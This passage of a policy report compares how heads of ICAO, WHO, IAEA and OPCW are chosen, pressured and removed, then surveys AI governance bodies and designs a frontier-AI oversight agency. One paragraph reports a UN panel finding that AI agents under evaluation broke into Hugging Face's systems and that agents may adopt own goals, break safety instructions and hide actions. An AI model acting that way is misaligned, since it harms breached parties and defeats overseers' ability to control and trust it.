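Losing its Council seat has not visibly changed Russia's conduct. In 2025 the Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for interfering with satellite navigation and deplored that the incidents kept recurring despite repeated warnings from the Council (ICAO).

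### Why rules unite and verdicts divide

ICAO members agree more easily on standards than on findings of fault, partly because experts settle most arguments about a standard before any diplomat sees it, whereas governments debate the findings themselves. But experts also investigated the Korean and Ryanair cases, and members still split over what to do with the results.

The consequences for the losing side matter more. A government that dislikes a standard can file a difference and carry on, so it has little reason to fight the text. It cannot opt out of a condemnation, which also names one country, may support claims for compensation and sets a precedent that other governments with air defences may come to regret. These consequences make the nine abstentions in 1984 easier to understand.

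Airlines also need common rules whatever their governments think of each other. Russian and Ukrainian pilots both benefit if runway markings mean the same thing everywhere. Governments disagree when a rule costs some countries more than others. ICAO's scheme for offsetting airlines' carbon emissions was written as technical standards, yet China, India and Russia objected for years because they expected it to burden their growing airlines more than those of richer countries.

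ICAO can use safety audits to criticize individual states without a political fight. Auditors ask every government the same questions, each government knows it will be audited, and diplomats do not vote on the result. The Secretary General's staff run the audits, so a Secretary General who wanted to shield a friendly state would have a better opportunity there than the President has in the Council.

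## Re-election, removal and funding

Governments promise not to give orders to the head of an international organization, but they still control things the head cares about, including re-election, the organization's funding and, for an ambitious official, the next job.

### Second and third terms

Long tenures used to be common in technical bodies. Marcolino Candau of Brazil ran the WHO for twenty years and Halfdan Mahler of Denmark for fifteen. Sigvard Eklund of Sweden led the IAEA for twenty years and Blix for sixteen. Of the four bodies, only the IAEA still has no term limit.

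Incumbents who want another term usually get it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), Boutros Boutros-Ghali is the only UN secretary-general who did not win reappointment. Voting records do not show when a head gave way to a government to avoid a contest. The recorded contests involve heads who had already displeased someone powerful.

Hiroshi Nakajima, a Japanese pharmacologist, sought a second five-year term as head of the WHO in 1993. His critics accused him of running the organization autocratically. The United States, Britain and most European countries backed his former deputy, Mohamed Abdelmoumene of Algeria. In January the Executive Board chose Nakajima by 18 votes to 13, largely because developing countries supported him, according to Time's *No. 2 for Dr. WHO*.

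Japan had campaigned hard for Nakajima. India Environment Portal's *The battle is won, but who won the war?* summarizes a *New York Times* report that the Japanese side had threatened or offered favours to 21 of the 31 Board members. Japan allegedly threatened to stop buying fish from the Maldives and coffee from Jamaica. It allegedly told Algeria that it would freeze a $250 million loan unless Abdelmoumene withdrew. The ballot was secret, so nobody can show that any of this changed a vote, but three changed votes would have defeated Nakajima.

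There is better evidence about the WHO's own money. Sheridan reported in *World health chief faces fraud inquiry* that some Board members had received WHO contracts, apparently in breach of normal procedures. The WHO's external auditor, Sir John Bourn, identified 65 contracts from the six months before the vote. Sheridan wrote in *An unhealthy situation in Geneva* that the auditors criticized how officials had awarded contracts to people in a position to support Nakajima. Bourn was also Britain's auditor general, and Britain wanted Nakajima out, but the contracts existed regardless. The Assembly elected Nakajima anyway. The following January, WHO (1994) issued provisional guidelines on employing Board members and giving them contracts.

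The United States, the IAEA's most powerful member, opposed a third term for ElBaradei but failed to prevent it. In December 2004 American spokesmen cited a general policy that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms. According to VOA, they declined to comment on a report that the United States had monitored ElBaradei's phone calls for damaging information. Fox News' *IAEA Postpones Vote After U.S. Opposition* attributed the campaign against him to his views on Iran and on Iraq before the war.

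To block ElBaradei, the United States needed 12 of the Board's 35 votes, including its own, and a candidate to replace him. Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, ruled himself out and that two Japanese diplomats apparently declined. Possible candidates from Brazil and South Korea were at a disadvantage because the agency had open questions about their own countries' nuclear programmes. Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* reports that no one was willing to run against him once France, Germany and some developing countries had made clear that they supported him.

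No other Board member backed the American position, according to RFE/RL. The United States dropped its opposition in June 2005, and the Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus. A Western diplomat quoted in Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA* (2005) said Washington hoped for a tougher line on Iran in exchange. In an interview published by the IAEA, ElBaradei told reporters that the Americans were joining an overwhelming majority. If there was a bargain, the United States got little from it, since ElBaradei later kept his staff's assessment of Iran's alleged weapons work out of his reports.

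The United States paid about a quarter of the agency's budget but could not find the eleven allies it needed to block ElBaradei's re-election. His position was unusually strong because it was clear by 2005 that he had been right about Iraq. A head without that record might have found fewer governments willing to defy Washington.

### Bustani's dismissal

Three years earlier the United States had succeeded in removing José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. Member states had renewed Bustani's four-year appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year before it was due to end.

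In February 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, and it later accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. He has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was making its case against Saddam Hussein. American officials have denied this. The timing makes his explanation plausible, but no independent body examined his account or the charges against him before he lost his job.

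The United States first put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council, which voted 17 to 5 for it, with 18 abstentions. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 members, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, which voted on 22 April by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him at once. That conference counts only votes for and against toward a two-thirds majority, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the participating delegations voted for it.

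The table compares the American-backed attempts to remove heads or deny them another term.

| Head | Decision | Votes opponents needed | Votes they got | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima, WHO, 1993 | Nomination for a second term | 16 of 31 | 13 | Stayed |
| Boutros-Ghali, UN, 1996 | Second term | One permanent member's veto | 1 | Left |
| Bustani, OPCW, March 2002 | Request to resign | 28 of 41 | 17 | Stayed |
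| Bustani, OPCW, April 2002 | Immediate dismissal | Two-thirds of votes for and against | 48 of 55 | Left |
| ElBaradei, IAEA, 2005 | Third term | 12 of 35 | No vote held | Stayed |

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that his removal was a political decision, so the tribunal had no jurisdiction. It also claimed that some states had accepted his renewal in 2000 only because there was no other candidate.

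The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected the OPCW's arguments on jurisdiction and set aside Bustani's dismissal. The judges held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political. They reasoned that a fixed term protects a head's independence only if the states cannot end it whenever they like. They accepted that removal might be justified in exceptional cases of grave misconduct, but only after the head had a chance to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. They found the states' reasons for dismissing Bustani "extremely vague".

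The judgment had little practical effect, because Bustani had not asked for his job back and his successor had been in office for a year. The tribunal awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, less any severance, and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had asked for one million euros, which he planned to give back to the OPCW to help developing countries. The OPCW had to pay the award, so most of the money came from states other than the one that had organized his removal.

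*Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, questions whether a tribunal for staff disputes should review such a decision at all, because the head of an organization is more than an employee. This objection is serious because governments may lose confidence in a head for reasons that no court could test, such as a collapse in working relations. But under the tribunal's ruling they could still wait for the term to end, which in Bustani's case meant three years.

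### Money as a lever

Donors who fail to unseat a head can still refuse the organization money. In 1995 the WHO asked for a 16.2 per cent budget increase, citing inflation and a weak dollar, and the Assembly approved 2.5 per cent, according to The Pharma Letter's *WHO Assembly Rejects Budget Requirements* (1995). Governments were also holding down budgets across the UN, so the small increase was probably not just a punishment for Nakajima. But his critics attacked him again at the same meeting, after Bourn had resigned as auditor and complained that the WHO's leadership would not cooperate.

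The United States went much further in 2025. Tedros was serving his last term, so it could not threaten him with electoral defeat. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect on 22 January 2026. In the order, he blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform, giving in to political pressure from member states and charging the United States too much.

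The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, most of it voluntary. It left roughly $260 million of its compulsory dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Tedros halved the senior management team at headquarters, and the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce, more than 2,000 jobs, by mid-2026. A network of more than 700 laboratories that track measles had depended entirely on American money.

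The US withdrawal harmed the WHO far more than it constrained Tedros. He kept his post, and nothing he has done since is clearly a concession to Washington. In 2026, American officials complained that the WHO had been slow to identify Ebola. Their own government had helped to shrink the agency, although part of the delay was due to the wrong laboratory test. The United States will have no vote on his successor in May 2027.

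Withholding money works better when it comes with a specific demand. In 2019 the United States withheld its ICAO dues and asked for stronger whistleblower protection, and ICAO changed its rules. A government that has left has nothing more to offer in return for a change. The threat of leaving may be useful, though, and the second Trump administration has made it credible elsewhere by announcing withdrawals from 31 other UN bodies in January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

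### Grossi's candidacy

Rafael Grossi's second term at the IAEA runs until December 2027. Argentina nominated him for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, and he has campaigned since then without leaving his post.

The UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly*, a resolution adopted in September 2025, asks candidates for secretary-general who hold positions in the UN system to "consider suspending their work" to avoid conflicts of interest. Governments added the request because several heads of UN bodies had campaigned while in office in 2016. In PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss*, Grossi replied that the text obliged him only to consider the matter, and that he had done so and concluded that the nature of his job required him to continue. Rebeca Grynspan, the early front-runner, announced that she would step down as head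 of the UN's trade and development body when she entered the race.

Grossi was right about the wording. Sam Daws, a former UN official, told PassBlue that the IAEA is a "related organization" outside the core UN system, which raised some doubt about whether the request covered it. He later commented under the article that it probably did. Grossi's work is a stronger defence, since the agency was dealing with two wars around nuclear plants and he was personally negotiating with Tehran, Moscow and Kyiv.

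Critics say Grossi's job gives him an unfair advantage, because it pays for travel and brings meetings with leaders such as Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. Grossi declared that he would pay for his campaign himself, but candidates have to disclose their funding only when they are nominated, so there is no public check on later funding. Critics also object that he needs the consent of states he has to judge. A former senior UN official suggested to PassBlue that Russia could tell Grossi to "back off" over Zaporizhzhia, and that an acting head who was not a candidate might resist more firmly.

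Iran made a similar accusation within days of his nomination. Its ambassador told the Security Council that Grossi was unfit for the UN post because he had not condemned the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, according to Vilches Arguello in *Iran Opposes Grossi's UN Secretary-General Candidacy*. But those attacks came five months before his nomination, and Iran had its own reasons to discredit him.

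The most concrete case came in November 2026, when Grossi proposed Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as deputy director general for nuclear energy. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 for helping to legitimize the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant, and his agency has since issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the choice "categorically unacceptable" and referred to Grossi's UN campaign (ABC News, *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post*, 2026). Grossi replied that he was appointing an individual with technical experience, not a country.

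Grossi went ahead with the appointment, and the European Union said it regretted the decision. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) reports that some experts suspect a deal with Moscow. Appointing a Russian is weak evidence of a deal, because the post customarily goes to one, and Mikhail Chudakov had held it since 2015. The agency suspended Chudakov in September over a book he had published under a pseudonym, which contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities. Grossi also proposed an American for another deputy's post in the same note to the Board.

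Grossi's choice of person is harder to defend, because he could have continued the custom by appointing a Russian with no connection to the occupied plant, which his staff have to monitor. No one has produced evidence that he expected a vote in return, and three permanent members still opposed him in the Security Council's poll two weeks later. But because Russia can veto his candidacy, even a sound appointment now looks like a possible favour, a suspicion he would have avoided by taking leave.

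### Possible remedies

Reformers have long proposed limiting heads to a single term. In 2015 the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, recommended one seven-year term for the UN Secretary-General, so that the holder would not have to court votes for re-election. This would also remove a reason to give contracts to the people who cast those votes, as Nakajima was accused of doing.

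The main objection to a single long term is that states would have to keep an incompetent head for years, whereas re-election lets them hold a poor head to account. In practice re-election is a weak check, because incumbents usually win and can use their office to help them do so. Nakajima served ten years under the renewable system, three more than a single seven-year term would have allowed. The UN's version of the check is worse, because one permanent member of the Security Council can block the re-election of a head whom every other member supports, as the United States did in 1996.

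Still, the fear of losing re-election may restrain heads in ways that never show up in a vote. The WHO's experience gives only limited support to either side, because its heads were not consistently bolder once they no longer faced re-election. Limiting heads to a single term also makes their next job more tempting, since they cannot stay in the current one.

A supermajority rule for removal protects an elected head only if it counts abstentions. If the vote of April 2002 had required two-thirds of the 98 delegations that took part, Bustani's opponents would have needed 66 votes and fallen 18 short. But a high threshold could also let a bloc with a third of the votes protect a corrupt head. The tribunal's requirement of a hearing before an independent body is a better safeguard against this than a lower threshold, since findings of misconduct make it harder for friendly governments to vote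 against removal.

Raising assessed (compulsory) dues would reduce the influence of donors who earmark their gifts. In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise these dues in stages towards half of the core budget, and in 2025 they approved the second increase, of 20 per cent. But governments can fail to pay their dues, as the United States has. Spreading the dues more evenly would help more, though other large economies would then have to pay more.

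A bar on seeking other posts has a precedent. In 1946 the General Assembly advised governments, without binding them, against immediately offering a retiring Secretary-General a post in which his confidential knowledge might embarrass other members. A strict ban across the UN system would exclude good candidates, as it would have excluded Kofi Annan, who was running UN peacekeeping when the Security Council chose him.

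Compulsory leave from the day of nomination is a more moderate rule. Both WHO regional directors now running for Director-General have gone on leave to campaign. At the IAEA, the same rule would have put an acting head in charge for more than a year, including during the second attack on Iran. Governments would have had to agree on that person. They would also need a way to replace a head who loses the race and returns to face governments that voted against him.

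## Existing and proposed international bodies for AI

No international official has authority over AI developers comparable to the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency or the IAEA's right to inspect. As of late 2026, there are two international expert panels, a loose network of national testing institutes, and one new organization, which China founded and Western governments have not joined.

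### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments. A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to non-military AI.

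The panel has forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reported that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them. The Secretary-General then drew up a list of forty for the Assembly to approve. Governments could nominate people but had no right to a place. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees.

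In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of appointees to the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

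Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said helped run a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one person without opposing the other thirty-nine. A single vote prevents blocs from trading support candidate by candidate, as they can in ITU elections, but it leaves most of the choice to the Secretary-General.

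The panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. As co-chairs, they do not run an organization, since UN officials provide the panel's staff support.

The panel can only publish, and has no right to enter companies or demand their records. Its main task is to write an annual report synthesizing existing research. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Global Dialogue first met in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

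In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarizes the findings. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of human control.

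The panel published this within months, without asking governments to vote on the text. The IAEA took much longer to publish its own analysis after Fukushima, although it had a large technical staff and a treaty role. The panel is freer than the IAEA because it can review public evidence without any government's cooperation, but it depends on companies for information they keep private.

Four days later, Ahmed (2026) questioned the panel's independence in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleging close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The September findings were critical of OpenAI, so the ties did not obviously soften them, but they may still matter in a less clear-cut case. At the February vote, Britain had urged the members to agree on procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements,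 and to publish them.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees a more lasting difficulty. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists must be free from political influence to be credible, and that institutions lose their authority when they lose this balance.

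### The safety report and the testing institutes

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and was set up much less formally. Governments agreed to it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The British government chose Bengio as chair and supplied the secretariat, which sits in its AI Security Institute. About thirty governments, the European Union, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what the text says.

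No international body voted on Bengio's appointment, and no rule governs the chair's nationality. The arrangement was quick to set up, and he published an interim report within seven months. Its weakness is that it depends on the goodwill of one host government. Bengio chaired both full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. He has led the two main international assessments of AI risk. One government picked him for the first role, and his fellow experts elected him to the second.

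National AI safety institutes are government offices that test advanced models. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Each government appoints the director of its own institute, and the network has no treaty, no elected head and no authority over companies or members.

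The United States chaired the network at first. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

### China's organization

China has gone furthest towards creating a conventional international organization for AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more soon joined, and lists sixteen members in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not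 the United States, Britain, Japan or any member of the European Union. WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to do so. By then there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

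According to Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article description of the agreement, a Council of member states makes the decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual meeting "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the Chairperson's powers. Neither Magliveras nor the official announcement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), mentions how members will choose the head of the secretariat. SESEC reported after the signing that the organization was still settling its leadership. This is a large gap compared with the IAEA and the WHO, whose founding documents specify how their heads are chosen.

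The Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Each member, including China, has one vote. The quorum is two-thirds of the membership, or 26 of the 38 members. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would carry a decision and 9 would block it. If all 38 voted, the thirteen African members could block any decision by voting together.

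In the early days, decisions could require far fewer members. Magliveras warns that with only three members, two would make a quorum and one vote in favour could be enough, though only if the other member present abstained. A few early members could still choose the first officials and write the financial rules before most signatories had ratified.

WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. With the Council's approval, WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals, provided that the money does not distort the organization's purposes. AI developers could therefore help fund it, a risk the WHO also faces because it depends on donors who earmark their gifts.

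The organization's tasks are to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, to train people, and to align national strategies, rules and technical standards for civilian AI. Magliveras describes no inspectors and no right to test models. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC compared it to the Belt and Road and left open whether it would spread Chinese-led standards. Most members have little AI industry of their own, so both the offer of help and the worry about influence are reasonable.

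### Calls and accords of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described the accord as mainly self-regulation. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

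The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed it. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Guterres went further on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where he urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The summit's declaration mostly asked for more investment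 in AI capacity in poorer countries.

Guterres has no power to create the framework himself, and most of the year he set will fall in his successor's term. The reports of his speech mention no new agency, head or staff.

Only WAICO creates an international office of its own, as the table shows.

| Body or accord | Who picks its leaders or experts | Nationality rule | What it can do | Own international office? |
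|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly votes; members elect co-chairs | At most two members per nationality; co-chairs from a developed and a developing country | Publish assessments | No, UN staff support it |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments name advisers | One adviser per government | Publish assessments | No, a British institute hosts it |
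| Network of AI institutes | Each government appoints its own institute's director | None | Compare methods and test jointly | No |
| WAICO | Council elects its Chairperson; method for the secretariat's head not announced | "Due regard" to geography for the Chairperson | Coordinate projects, rules and standards | Yes, in Shanghai |
| White House Accord | Companies choose their own safety teams and auditors | None | Voluntary commitments | No |
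| Paris Call | No leaders or experts | None | Voluntary commitments | No |

### Proposals for a body with authority

The best-known proposal is an agency modelled on the IAEA. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced systems. An international authority would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict how companies deployed them. The post did not discuss who would lead the authority or hire its inspectors. Guterres welcomed the idea the next month but pointed out that only governments could create such an agency.

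A UN advisory body of about 39 members, serving in a personal capacity, considered an international AI agency but stopped short of recommending one. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus that did not bind any member on every point. The report says that if the risks became more serious, governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Governments took up its proposals for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, neither of which has such powers.

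In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization, modeled partly on ICAO, that would certify countries, not companies. Its auditors would check whether a country's own regulator enforced international standards. Participating countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialized chips and other inputs. The incentive to comply would therefore come from trade, as it did when Thailand reformed its aviation regulator. The proposal is stricter than ICAO's practice because participating governments would have to act on a failed audit. The international staff's certification decisions would also be worth a great deal of money to the countries concerned, so governments would have strong reasons to care who made them.

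Other authors have drafted treaty text. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI, track advanced chips and prohibit some research. Its executive council and technical secretariat would share their names with the governing and inspecting organs of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body that dismissed José Bustani. The secretariat would check the location and use of chips, so its inspectors would work inside data centres in both the United States and China, and each country would have reason to suspect inspectors from the other.

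*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a joint research laboratory, a tribunal for disputes, and an international AI safety commission to set and enforce limits. The tribunal's judges would be separate from the regulator, unlike at ICAO.

### Opponents and doubters

The American government is the most important opponent of international control of AI, because American companies build the strongest models. Its representative told the General Assembly that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Trump rejected international control more explicitly in September. The government accepts some oversight, since it has a testing institute and asked companies to hire auditors, but it objects to other countries having a say in it.

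The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

Some analysts doubt that a single body is possible. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead. Another objection is that the IAEA is a poor comparison, because inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it in minutes. The draft treaties would therefore track chips, which are physical and come from few manufacturers. Tracking would work best against the largest training runs, and much less well once a model had leaked or developers had learned to train a dangerous one with fewer chips.

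The record of formal agreements partly supports the doubters. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Almost two years later, Magliveras wrote that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. He also saw no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. He still thinks regulation has to be global, and he blames the UN's inaction for leaving room for an organization that one state designed.

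## Choosing and staffing a body that oversees frontier AI

A body that could test frontier models and inspect the data centres where companies train them would need a head, inspectors and a board of governments. No such body exists, so the evidence for any design comes from the oversight of other hazards, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

### How AI differs

Very few countries host frontier developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a council of two members, the United States and China. The IAEA has mostly had trouble with states weaker than those that dominate its Board, but an AI body would spend most of its effort inspecting its most powerful members.

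The developers are also companies, so a government stands between them and any foreign inspector. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model, citing security concerns, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. Inspectors without a government's legal powers depend on companies' goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their best models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 because Anthropic chose to give it access, and it was the only government body outside the United States to test the model.

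Most of the people who could inspect frontier AI companies work for them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of them are critical to building frontier models.

Models also change within months, while the heads of the four technical bodies serve terms of three to five years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists slow diplomacy and the risk that the industry captures its regulator as limits on copying the IAEA.

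### Electing the head on a 20-seat board

In an election open to all members, like the ITU's, other governments could easily outvote the few host states. A smaller board can give the hosts more weight, as the IAEA's board does by reserving seats for advanced nuclear states.

Suppose a board has 20 seats and host states hold four of them, for example the United States, China, Britain and France. The table compares three voting rules, assuming that everyone votes. The double majority requires votes from more than half of all members and more than half of the hosts. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, has a different double majority that counts participating countries and their contributions separately. Jakobeit, in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, considered whether the Facility's rule could serve as a model elsewhere.

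| Rule | Votes to win | Votes to block | Can the hosts block a candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 | All four, with six other members |
| Two-thirds | 14 | 7 | All four, with three other members |
| Double majority | 11, including 3 hosts | 10, or 2 hosts | Any two hosts |

Five hypothetical candidates show whom each rule shuts out.

| Candidate | Hosts in favour | Others in favour | Total | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Double majority |
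|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former executive of a leading developer | 4 | 5 | 9 | Out | Out | Out |
| Campaigner for a halt to frontier training | 0 | 14 | 14 | Wins | Wins | Out |
| Diplomat whom China opposes | 3 | 9 | 12 | Wins | Out | Wins |
| Scientist whom the United States and Britain oppose | 2 | 12 | 14 | Wins | Wins | Out |
| Regulator with few opponents | 3 | 12 | 15 | Wins | Wins | Wins |

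Under a two-thirds rule, the other sixteen members can elect a head whom all four hosts reject, so the rule protects the hosts less than it seems to. It mainly excludes divisive candidates such as the diplomat. Under the double majority, any two hosts can block a candidate, but the hosts still need seven other votes to elect their favourite.

The double majority would favor the United States over China. The United States would need only Britain or France to block a candidate, while China would have to win over a Western government. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, "most" would mean both, so each would have a veto. With five hosts, it would take three to block a candidate. Governments would therefore fight as hard over the definition of a host state as over the majority.

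The double majority still looks like the best of the three for choosing the head. There is strong evidence that access depends on the inspected state's consent, as it did for Grossi in Iran and Ukraine, but much weaker evidence that a state is more willing to admit inspectors if it had a say in choosing the head. No case tests this directly, and some governments have later turned against a head they had accepted.

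The rule also needs a way to break deadlocks, which the UN Security Council lacks. A final ballot by simple majority, like the WHO's, would defeat the rule's purpose, because supporters of a candidate the hosts had blocked could wait for that ballot. A better fallback is an acting head from the secretariat who has full powers but may not run for the post. In 2019 the IAEA's acting head was also a candidate.

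The treaty should also specify how abstentions count. If the rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast, a candidate with 13 votes for and 7 against falls short, but wins if one opponent abstains, because 13 of 19 is enough. Amano won the IAEA post this way in 2009.

### Term and removal

Technical limits on AI need revising far more often than the head of the overseeing body needs replacing, so the speed of AI does not call for short terms. A head with a two-year term would also spend most of it campaigning. Scher and colleagues give their Director-General four years, renewable once, and let the council recall him or her. Because the council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China alone could recall the head, though either could refuse a second term.

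Limiting the head of the body to a single term of about six years would remove the need to please others to win re-election. The case for this limit is modest, because WHO heads who no longer faced re-election were not consistently bolder.

The evidence on removal is stronger, because the OPCW's dismissal of José Bustani shows what can happen when abstentions don't count. If a 20-seat board split in the same proportions as that vote, ten governments could remove a head with one opposed and nine abstaining. Requiring votes from 14 of the 20 members, after a hearing before an independent panel, would prevent that.

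### What the head may do alone

The power to publish findings is the one best supported by evidence. Amano published the IAEA's evidence on Iran's weapons work, much of which ElBaradei had held back under the same rules. After Fukushima, nothing barred Amano from publishing an analysis, but he waited. A treaty could make publication depend less on the leader's temperament by requiring the body to publish each finding within, say, thirty days, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

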